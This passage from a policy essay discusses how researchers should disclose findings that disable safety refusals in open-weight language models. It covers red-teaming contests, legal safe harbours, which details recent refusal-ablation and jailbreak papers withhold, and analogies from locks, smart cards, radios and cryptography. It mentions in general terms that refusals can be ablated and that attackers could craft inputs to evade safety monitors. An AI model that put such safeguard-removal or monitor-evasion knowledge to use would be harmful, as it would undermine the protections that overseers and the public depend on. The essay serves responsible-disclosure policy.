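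MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants, and Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, counted over 600 competing teams. Winners publicly announced their results and the subjects of their work, so OpenAI was evidently not paying them to keep quiet.

The contest had benefits that did not depend on secrecy. The company could use the results to improve later models and the tests it runs on them. Companies that had built products on gpt-oss could learn which problems to guard against. The contest also gave researchers a reason to examine a model that attackers could examine anyway.

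The contest came too late to affect the most important decision, whether to publish the weights. An outside review before the release involved fewer people but had more influence. In that review, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) examined how OpenAI was testing the models' worst-case risks. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted 5 of 6 urgent recommendations and 8 of 17 overall.

The review also shows that a confidentiality agreement can be fairly mild. Before METR published its account, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the final paper, because OpenAI regards the contents of such drafts as confidential. METR agreed, publicly disclosed the edit, and did not change its conclusions. Readers lost a detail about how OpenAI had responded to one recommendation, but they know roughly what was removed.

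A developer could combine the two approaches by giving vetted researchers the weights a few weeks before release and paying them to find ways to disable the safeguards. A secrecy agreement would make sense during those weeks, while the developer can still act. It should end on a fixed date soon after the weights become public, because from then on attackers can study the model too.

Paying a researcher to stay silent after release would achieve much less. The agreement binds only her, and anyone else with the weights can repeat the work. At a rate of four independent rediscoveries a year, a finding has less than a 2% chance of staying secret for twelve months. Within a year or so, the developer would probably be paying her to keep quiet about something others already knew, and she would be unable to help people trying to defend against it.

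### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher may also hesitate to report a finding for fear of being punished for the research. Safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from penalties. Anthropic, for instance, says it will not take legal action against people who follow the rules of its security programme. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and the programme does not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, so a person who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

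The protection a company's promise gives also depends on the law. The main US law against unauthorised computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a safe harbour works largely by authorising the researcher's access. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* drew attention to a pending appeal between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over whether an AI agent has authorised access when a customer gives it her login but Amazon forbids this. The ruling could affect researchers who use AI agents to test hosted models.

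Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, is a separate risk. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it refused one for AI security research. According to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*, a new round opened in June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August, which gave supporters another chance to argue for the exemption.

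As drafted, the proposed reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act would help very few people. The proposed defence would cover only UK nationals who hold active chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council, and only when they scan systems. *Policy Pulse* cites an estimate that roughly 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals would be covered. The defence would leave out independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters. In July 2026 the reform still had no parliamentary timetable, and a cybersecurity bill then moving through Parliament did not include it.

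Someone who studies her own downloaded copy of an open-weight model mostly does not need legal protection of this kind. She is using her own computer, so laws on unauthorised access mostly do not apply. The developer has published the weights without a technical lock, so there is normally nothing to bypass under section 1201. The licence may also explicitly allow her work. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, for example, which permits people to modify and redistribute the model.

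An ordinary bounty is less attractive to a person who has her own copy of the model. People who test a hosted model may accept strict terms in return for access and protection from a lawsuit, but she already has access and rarely needs the protection. A developer who wants to hear from her first has to offer something else, such as money, early access to the next model, or a prompt reply from someone who can act on the report.

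Some open-weight licences, however, restrict how people may use the model, and certain outputs are illegal to produce or possess whichever model generated them. Distributing a modified copy may also raise legal questions that studying it privately does not. A researcher who tests whether her finding also works on a company's hosted model is subject to that company's terms and to computer-access laws, so she should ask for permission first.

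## What to hold back from a publication

After warning anyone who can act on a finding, a researcher still has to decide how much of it to publish. Holding back the proof of concept usually gives users time to install a patch. But no patch will reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a researcher who withholds details in that case needs a different reason and a different way to decide when to release them.

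The decision is much easier when patches exist. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could find known flaws in old versions of WordPress plugins. The researchers saw no major ethical problem with the experiments, because newer versions of the plugins were out and had presumably fixed the flaws. They planned to publish all their code, data and prompts. They considered the prompts too unsophisticated to cause much concern, and expected the benefits to defenders to outweigh the risks.

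### Seven levels of detail

When a finding can disable safeguards, a researcher can choose how much to publish, from a single sentence to a ready-made model. The entries below are judgements about who gains from each level of disclosure, not measurements.

| What the researcher publishes | People checking the result | Defenders | Skilled attackers | Unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Almost nothing to check | A warning | Knowledge that a search will succeed | Nothing |
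| Explanation | A hypothesis to test | Where to strengthen or monitor the model | Often enough to work out a method | Little |
| Measurements | The size and reach of the effect | Which models need attention | Which models to target | Little |
| Full method | Enough to repeat the experiment | A test for their own models | Days of work saved | Little without help |
| Code | Details missing from the paper | A faster test | Hours of work saved | Enough for a patient hobbyist |
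| Easy tool | Little more than the code | Routine testing for small companies | Convenience | Nearly everything |
| Altered model | A quick confirmation | A sample to study | Little | Everything, with no work |

A researcher can leave out easy-to-use tools and altered models, which help unskilled attackers most, with almost no loss to science. People checking the result benefit most from the explanation, the measurements and the method. Withholding the tools and models could have a substantial effect, judging by the surge in modified models after somebody automated the 2024 method.

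Even if a publication says only that a safeguard can be disabled, a skilled attacker learns that there is a weakness worth looking for. Such a claim is also a poor basis for anyone else's decisions, because a developer can dismiss it and a customer cannot tell whether it applies to the model she uses.

Measurements can be sensitive too. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of a modified model with 320 billion parameters, lists the subjects on which the model still refused requests. It argues that the list helps defenders and does not help an attacker remove the remaining refusals. That is probably right about removal, but an attacker can also work out from the list which subjects the model no longer refuses.

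### Why the explanation is hard to redact

Interpretability papers are often harder to redact than browser security advisories. A browser vendor can leave out how to trigger a flaw because readers only need to know which versions are affected and where to get the update. In an interpretability paper, the useful part and the sensitive part are often the same, because researchers test their explanation of how a safeguard works by disabling it. Anyone who understands the explanation therefore knows what to disable, but leaving it out would prevent readers from judging whether the researchers are right.

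The ethics statement in *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training works inside models, acknowledges that the experiments are "in principle an uncensoring recipe". It adds that the recipe requires access to the weights, but this is little reassurance for an open-weight model because everybody has that access.

An explanation can also help attackers who never alter a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that attackers who know which internal features a safety monitor relies on may write inputs that avoid activating them. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that look for security flaws in code. The researchers found a mechanism they call a "safety detector", and someone who knew about it might write vulnerable code that the model passes as safe. They judged transparency worth the risk and advised companies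 to test their systems for such evasion. A company that runs its own detector can test it this way and change it if it fails.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a less sensitive experiment. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tested claims about model components using simple computation prompts and a small controlled model, and reported only aggregate results. This approach suits questions about research methods, but it is less suitable for questions about refusal in a widely used model, because readers want to know whether that model has the weakness.

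*Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to avoid publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour "when warranted", but rejects dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general. These positions are compatible, but such general advice leaves researchers to decide for themselves when an analysis is too detailed to publish.

A researcher can at least include advice for defenders. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that disclosures about machine-learning flaws emphasise mitigations over patches, because patches often fix the flaw only partly. If a finding shows how to disable a model's refusals, the researcher could advise companies that use the model to add a filter outside it, which would help them without helping an attacker.

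### What recent papers withhold

Researchers who study refusal removal disagree about what to withhold from publication. *SafeEvo*, *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) and *Ablating Safety* (2026) all explain their choices.

| Paper | Published or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeEvo* | Explanation, settings and code | Harmful answers and attack material |
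| *Not All Refusals Are Equal* | Findings, method, code and datasets | Altered models |
| *Ablating Safety* | Test and scoring code, cleaned-up prompts, aggregate results | Altered models, harmful answers and enabling prompts, unless under controlled access |
| *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* | Explanation and results by subject | Attack code, the numerical values it needs, and the prompts behind them |

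*Not All Refusals Are Equal* promises to release code but withholds its altered models, a policy it describes as "transparency without enablement". That seems optimistic, because a competent programmer could use the code to recreate the models if it covers the whole experiment. Withholding the models keeps them from people without that skill, but according to the same statement, those people can already download other altered models.

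The decision in *Ablating Safety* to publish scoring code is more useful for replication. Researchers who build their own version of the method can score it with that code and compare their results with the paper's. An attacker gains only a way to measure success, which he could develop without help.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* withholds most of the attack, although it acknowledges that the basic method and working code have been public since 2024 and that the modified model it studied was already available. The withheld material is mainly the engineering needed to apply the method to a very large model. Withholding it probably deters some people, at least until somebody else does the same work.

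Jailbreak researchers have an easier task because they can usually describe a result without printing the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations with three hosted models and obtained four jailbreaks. *ADVERSA* describes the successful approaches in general terms, withholds the exact prompts and two of the five harmful goals, and offers researchers the full material on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the developers because the approaches were already well known. But the release included the automated system that wrote the prompts. Anyone who can run it can produce new ones, so withholding the originals provides little protection.

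The bug-bounty programme 0DIN decides how much to publish for each report. It publishes general details of its disclosures, such as the affected model and the type of weakness, according to Thal's *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (2026). For a vetted subset, it also releases the prompts and the signs that defenders can use to recognise an attack.

### Withholding code when AI can write it

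Withholding code protects people only until someone else recreates it. AI has sped up that work for ordinary software flaws, and The Decoder has reported AI turning patches into working exploits in half an hour.

A software patch reveals more than a research paper because it contains the exact lines of code that changed, while a paper may leave out small decisions that took weeks to get right. But someone rebuilding a method for removing refusals can check each attempt immediately by asking the altered model a question it used to refuse. An AI agent can use the answer to correct its code and try again, without needing a person to judge its progress.

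The attacker also has an easier job than a scientist who wants to check the paper, because the attacker can stop at the first version that works. The scientist has to match the original settings closely enough to tell whether the reported numbers are right, so withholding the code may delay the scientist more than the attacker.

Withholding code causes a longer delay if the method needs scarce hardware or long experimentation, and even a short delay may put off people who are only curious. A researcher can roughly estimate the delay by giving an AI agent her draft without the code, along with the public weights, and timing how long it takes to rebuild the method. She should run the agent on her own computers to keep the draft private.

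If the agent succeeds in an afternoon, withholding the code for three months will achieve very little. If it fails, she has learned less, because a better agent may succeed soon. The test may also show that the agent succeeds only when it has one particular paragraph, in which case she could consider withholding that paragraph and releasing more of the code.

### Restricted material and cryptographic commitments

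A researcher can give different readers different amounts of detail instead of withholding material from everyone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need details to improve their systems. It makes openness the default but advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from what they release. This matters for interpretability because a description without code may be enough to reconstruct the method.

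In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) applied a similar division to a catalogue of 41 weaknesses in systems built on language models. Schwarz makes the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results public, but shares the full transcripts only with affected companies and, in confidence, with peer reviewers.

When a model had written potentially harmful code, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths with neutral placeholders but kept the overall structure. This works if the code can't be used without those details. Interpretability findings are harder to redact this way because a skilled attacker may need only the structure.

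Readers of the public set have to trust that the restricted set exists and supports the paper. Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a partial check called a cryptographic commitment. The researcher runs the restricted archive through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the reviewers and companies. When they later receive the archive, they repeat the calculation. If the strings match, she has not changed the archive since then, because finding a different archive with the same string is practically impossible.

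A plain hash can give away a short secret. If the withheld item is a number from 1 to 100, anyone can hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to combine the secret *m* with a long random number *r* before hashing:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

The researcher publishes the commitment *c* and keeps *r* private until she reveals *m*. If she publishes *c* with a reliable date, she can also prove later that she had the result first, so waiting does less harm to her career. The commitment does not show that her experiment was sound, since she could also commit to invented data.

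### Rules at institutions and conferences

Some institutions have written rules for these decisions, although many still assume that a flaw can be patched. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to detect models specialised for producing child sexual abuse material without generating any. In the disclosure statement, the team asks anyone who finds a way around the detector to send them a working demonstration privately, and encourages publication after every current user has the patch. This can work if the team knows who uses the detector, but the same condition would keep findings about a released language model secret permanently.

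Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally publishes a security vulnerability within 60 days of notifying the developer. It may withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. The policy counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a technical fix is feasible, so a method for removing refusals from public weights would probably fall outside the 60-day rule. Transluce would then decide case by case, and the policy sets no time limit on withholding dangerous details.

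MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has changed its reasons for keeping the attacks in its jailbreak test private. In October 2025, it said it was "following cybersecurity norms". A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) argued that a benchmark differs from an ordinary vulnerability report because it publicly compares products. The paper also aimed to keep developers from training their models on the test, which would raise scores without making the models more robust. This concern applies whether or not anyone can patch the vulnerabilities.

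Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They published an overall grade for each of eight open-weight models, but reported results by type of harm only for all eight combined. They withheld the prompts and code and did not identify the attacks. MLCommons's June 2026 benchmarking policy sets the rules for notifying developers and letting them decline publication. Because all eight models were open-weight, a developer could decline only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did.

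Publishing more can sometimes improve safety. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish those results eventually but held them back because they were not accurate enough. Its automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones.

Academic conferences could also ask researchers to justify what they release. NeurIPS, where Arditi and colleagues presented the refusal paper, uses a checklist to ask researchers whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) answers that the question does not apply, because the paper is about interpretability and poses no such risk. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the same answer,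 saying that it releases only research code.

Both answers may be right for those papers. But the examples in the safeguards question are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so a paper could explain exactly how to disable a safeguard, include the code, and still answer that the question does not apply, as long as it released no altered model. The last of the seven levels of detail is the only one the question clearly covers.

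### The cost to replication and the insiders' advantage

Withholding material makes mistakes harder to find. In the MLCommons test, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, that the judge may have misjudged the answers, or that the models detected the attacks. Outsiders could help find the cause if they had the prompts and answers, but MLCommons shares those only with authorised auditors and researchers. JailbreakBench, a rival benchmark, requires submitters to release their material openly.

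An outsider can check an interpretability finding by downloading the model and running her own experiment. If she can't reproduce the result, she cannot easily tell whether it was wrong or the researchers left out a detail she needed. She can ask for the missing material, but someone has to answer and decide that she qualifies. A researcher working alone may have no good way to check who is asking.

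Restricted access also favours people with the right connections. Under Schwarz's arrangement, a company whose product failed can inspect the full transcripts, while an academic who doubts the results has no automatic right to see them. The company can use the transcripts to improve its product or prepare a rebuttal. If the work is a benchmark, the company could also train its model on the attacks.

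MLCommons has let one member organisation review its attack implementations. A Google DeepMind employee co-authored the benchmark, which tested Google's Gemma among other models. There is no sign that anyone misused the material, but outsiders would reasonably want to know who has seen it. MLCommons could publicly name the people and organisations that have access without revealing any of the attacks.

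Biologists also use managed access, giving sensitive material only to vetted people. A researcher who does this with the code for a refusal finding can limit the vetted group's advantage by setting a date to release the code to everyone. She should release it sooner if somebody else publishes an equivalent method, because the restriction then mainly delays people who want to check her work.

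## Earlier flaws that could not be patched

Long before open-weight models, researchers found flaws in locks, smart cards, car keys and police radios already in use that no routine update could fix. Most of these objects could still be replaced, though doing so was often slow and expensive. Artists' images and recorded messages are more like downloaded weights, because the copy that matters may belong to someone who wants the protection removed.

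### Master keys

Many offices, schools and blocks of flats have locks that open with either an individual key or a master key that fits every door. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of code-breaking to these locks. He showed in *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (Blaze, 2003) that someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. His fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), warned that virtually all mechanical master-key systems were at least theoretically vulnerable. Making the key took little skill and left no evidence, so anyone who had ever held a key to the building was a potential intruder.

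Blaze finished the research in autumn 2002 and privately sent details to people in the lock trade, law enforcement and security. By January no one had a fix, and he had some evidence that the method was circulating in the underground. He decided that a public warning would now do more good than harm, and put the whole paper online. A separate organisation offered a video demonstration, but only to qualified security professionals.

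The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Blaze also suggested partial measures, such as dividing a building's locks into smaller systems so that each master key opened fewer doors. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but few companies sold them. Owners could take any of these steps without the manufacturer's help if they knew about the problem.

Locksmiths were furious with Blaze. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003), he wrote that most of their letters called him a moron, because everyone already knew the method, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. These complaints are more compatible than Blaze thought, since a method can be familiar to locksmiths and still be new to most burglars. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote on a security mailing list that the techniques were more than a century old and that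 the trade association taught them in a course.

Other critics questioned whether customers needed the warning. According to Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, most people in physical security believed users were not the best judges of their own risks. Bram Cohen (2003) asked Blaze why he had not consulted a single locksmith before calling the attack new, and whether he knew what better locks cost or how often burglars used each method. The last two questions were fair, since a building owner would need the answers to decide whether new locks were worth the money.

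Blaze's best reply was that secrecy had removed the demand for a fix. He had heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over half a century without warning anyone, and in that time the resistant designs had sold badly because customers had no reason to pay extra for them. AI developers' customers could end up in a similar position, since few will ask for refusals that withstand tampering if they don't know how easily the present ones can be removed.

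It is hard to tell how many buildings changed their locks afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case as an example of a solution that exists but is costly to adopt.

### A transport card and a failed lawsuit

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip from the Dutch manufacturer NXP. In 2008 it was in more than two billion smart cards, including public-transport cards and passes to government buildings, according to Fudzilla's *Dutch University sued for discovering RFID flaws* (2008). That March, researchers led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University in Nijmegen found that they could copy the cards. They told the Dutch government and NXP, and in June Jacobs showed that a copied card would give him free travel in London. They held back their technical paper until a conference in October, so for several months the public knew the cards were weak but did not have the full method.

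The university had sent its research to NXP for review (SecureIDNews' *Nohl*, 2008), and NXP responded by suing. The company argued that criminals would use the paper to break into secure buildings and travel without paying, causing considerable damage worldwide (EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*). A judge temporarily barred the researchers from speaking about their work while the case was pending (Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren*, 2008).

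On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused to stop publication. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reported that the court's main ground was that freedom of expression covers scientific articles and that a democratic society has a strong interest in seeing research results published. The court weighed this against NXP's commercial interests and found for the researchers (SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008)). According to one press account quoted in the timeline *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), the judge would have limited free speech only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society". The court also held that NXP's losses came from making and selling the chip, not from the article (The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008)).

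That last argument settles who was to blame for the flaw, but not when the details should be published. NXP's director Fred Rausch told reporters that the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning, and that the article would appear before it had time to take extra security measures (DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008)). He had a point, since seven months is a short time to replace cards and readers in dozens of cities. But the details might not have stayed secret much longer anyway, because another group, which included the graduate student Karsten Nohl, had already broken the chip's encryption in 2007.

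Over the next few years, transport operators in London and the Netherlands moved to cards with stronger chips. They could do this because they both issued the cards and ran the readers. Cloned cards became worthless once the readers stopped accepting them. A downloaded model has no equivalent of the reader, because it runs on its owner's computer without anyone else's approval.

### A two-year injunction over car keys

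Five years after the Arnhem ruling, an English judge took a different view of research that came partly from the same university. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham had studied Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser system that prevents a car's engine from starting unless the car recognises a chip in the key. Makes including Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo used it. The researchers found weaknesses that could let a thief bypass the system.

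The researchers warned the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, about nine months before they were due to present their paper at a security conference in Washington. Volkswagen asked them to publish a version without the most sensitive details. They declined, and the company went to the High Court in London. In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction that blocked the paper's publication.

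The judge decided that the security of millions of cars outweighed academic freedom. He was also concerned that publishing the secret algorithm could breach someone's confidence. The researchers had worked it out from a program available online since 2009, and he thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly. This second concern has little relevance to open-weight models, because the developer has deliberately made the weights public.

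Verdult and his colleagues published *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* in August 2015, after a settlement. Two years of litigation and negotiation had delayed the paper but removed only one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations.

It is less clear whether the delay helped drivers. Fixing an existing car meant replacing parts in both the car and its keys, which was too expensive to do at scale. Volkswagen said in 2015 that its current Golf and Passat did not allow the attack, so people who had bought a newer car during the delay were better off. The number of cars at risk also fell as old ones were scrapped. But the injunction bound only the researchers, and any thief who had the online program could study it as they had. Owners who had known more about the weakness might have bought a cheap mechanical steering lock.

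### Police radios

Police forces, emergency services, armies and infrastructure operators in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard. ETSI, which sets the standard, had kept its encryption algorithms secret since the 1990s. Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue recovered the algorithms from a radio and found five vulnerabilities. The most contentious was in a cipher meant for commercial and export use. The cipher shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, few enough for an ordinary computer to break. The researchers called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength.

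Midnight Blue reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021. The centre helped warn manufacturers, governments and users, and the public announcement came in July 2023. The researchers withheld the technical details for another two weeks, until the August conferences where they presented *All Cops Are Broadcasting*. The process took about 20 months, much longer than the 90 days then usual for software. Nobody is known to have asked a court to stop the researchers.

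A long embargo is easier to defend here than in most of the other cases. Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with new firmware, but the shortened key was part of the cipher itself, so affected users had to switch ciphers or add another layer of encryption. That meant testing and reconfiguring radios that emergency crews needed every day. These users wanted to keep their conversations private, and they could use the extra months to protect them.

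Whoever weakened the cipher presumably knew about the flaw from the beginning, so it was probably never completely secret, even during the embargo. Users outside the organisations that had been warned relied on the cipher throughout the 20-month embargo. After the disclosure, ETSI decided to publish the algorithms, which it had kept secret for decades, so that outsiders could examine them.

### Images that artists had already posted

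Glaze is a free tool from the University of Chicago that helps artists stop image generators from copying their style. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a generator that trains on the picture learns the wrong style. In June 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that low-effort, widely available techniques could defeat Glaze and two similar tools.

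The dispute that followed was partly about how much protection is enough. Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project, argued that no security tool is perfect and that making mimicry harder still helps artists. He may well have been right about people who copy a style casually, since many of them would give up at a small obstacle. His team released a strengthened version of Glaze that same month.

The new version could not protect pictures that were already online. An artist could replace a protected picture with a better-protected one, but anyone who had saved the first still had it. Carlini argued in an essay called *Why I Attack* that this was a reason to publish quickly. Artists had to choose their protection when they posted, while a mimic could wait for a better attack and apply it to everything he had saved.

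Delay would therefore have made the problem larger, because each month more artists would have trusted the tool and posted work they might otherwise have kept offline. The number of cars with vulnerable keys, by contrast, was falling as new models replaced old ones. Publication did harm artists who had already posted, because it showed mimics that the protection could be removed. A researcher could have reduced that harm by warning artists in general terms first and describing the techniques later. This would probably not have delayed mimics much, because the techniques were ordinary and a competent mimic would have tried them.

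### Cryptography in December 2026

In the most recent case, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects much of the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models, but the weaknesses had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

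The companies told the US government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these private conversations took place in the summer, and that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public learned of the discovery on 2 December, when the NSA (2026), the US agency that both breaks codes and protects government communications, urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. Eight technology companies then urged everyone else to do the same.

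Outsiders still know very little about what the companies found. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption, was affected (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

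This limited disclosure worked unusually well because the replacement already existed. A bank can switch to post-quantum encryption without knowing what is wrong with its present system, but a researcher who has found a way to remove refusals can't point companies to an equivalent replacement.

Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected production systems, so delaying publication would not have protected anyone.

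#### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies issued a joint statement two days later that did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

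Companies seem to have paused this research anyway. In a Reuters report of 6 December, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei, writing the same day, was less sure that every company had complied. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings.

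Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, had argued against such a slowdown on 4 December. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing a discovery, particularly when defenders need time to assess it and respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself for two reasons. First, people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, so fewer attempts give them less reason to trust it. Second, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by some researchers does not stop their adversaries from finding the same thing.

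Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but the facts of the case support her second reason. Two competing companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made much the same point to Reuters, saying there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

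The case for a pause depends on the risk of theft as well as rediscovery. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a result that has not been produced can't be stolen. A short pause may be worth the lost research if it keeps a practical attack out of circulation while banks and governments change their systems. But defenders need the same research to judge how urgent the change is and whether the new methods are sound, so an open-ended pause would leave them guessing.

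Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions because of its strong interest in encryption. But the NSA also breaks codes. If it sees every finding first, it will learn of attacks it could use as well as flaws it should help to fix, and outsiders will have trouble checking whether it uses the attacks or helps to fix the flaws.

### Messages that someone has already recorded

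Two computers that open a secure connection usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets them agree on a temporary key even if others are listening. They then use that key to encrypt their messages. An eavesdropper can't read the messages, but he can record the whole exchange. If he later learns how to break the public-key cryptography, he can recover the temporary key from his recording and read the messages.

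The sender of an encrypted message can delete her own copy or encrypt it again with a better method, but neither changes the copy an eavesdropper has already saved. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, a warning that Sabin (2026) also emphasised in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

A simple rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who should worry. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* the number of years until attackers can break the old kind. The last message sent under the old system goes out in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. It is in danger if

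*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years, needs one year to replace its encryption, and has ten years before attackers can break the old encryption. The last record sent under the old encryption must stay private until year 21, but an eavesdropper who copied it can read it from year 10, so it is exposed for 11 years. If keeping the flaw secret delays attackers by one year, the exposure falls to 10 years. If the hospital replaced its encryption today, it would protect every new record but not those already copied.

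An embargo on the method therefore helps somewhat even with old messages, because information usually becomes less sensitive with age. It helps more by giving organisations time to protect new messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought the conversion of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Some hardware is closer to the locks and transport cards. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, and in some of them the checking method is built in and hard to change. The NSA warns that such equipment may need costly replacement. Owners who replace it do get a device that resists the attack.

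### What is different about model weights

With most of these flaws, people had to decide whether to make an expensive replacement, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and wants to remove its refusals has no reason to replace it.

| Case | From private warning to full details | What can replace the flawed object | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-key locks | A few months | Different locks | Buildings that keep the old ones |
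| MIFARE Classic | About 7 months | New cards and readers | Sites that still accept old cards |
| Megamos Crypto | About 33 months | New parts or a newer car | Older cars |
| TETRA | About 20 months | New firmware or a different cipher | Unconverted radios and old recordings |
| Glaze | No long embargo | Better protection for new images | Images that people have saved |
| Cryptography in 2026 | Details still secret | Post-quantum methods for new messages | Recorded messages |
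| Refusals in open weights | No embargo in 2024 | A new model, if the user wants one | Every copy of the old file |

A building owner who replaces his locks pays for them and gets the benefit, and the same is broadly true of the transport operator and the police force. They were delayed by money, logistics and ignorance. A warning or a deadline can reduce all three obstacles, but neither would persuade someone who prefers a model without refusals.

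An old model file also stays useful. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can use it to answer the same questions next year as today, whereas a burglar's master key stops working when the owner changes the locks.

Saved images and recorded messages resemble model weights most closely, because an adversary may hold the copy and no one else can change it. However, a recorded message gives him only a particular secret, which may or may not still be damaging in 20 years. Removing a model's refusals exposes no one's private information, but it gives the user any help the model can provide, as often as he likes. The damage therefore depends heavily on how capable the model was when its developer released it.

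Developers also have an advantage over the makers of locks and cards. The locks Blaze examined had already been in use for decades, and NXP had sold its chip for years before anyone broke it. Model developers already know from the 2024 refusal result roughly what attackers will do, and can plan for it before releasing a model.

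## Publication of dual-use research in biology and AI

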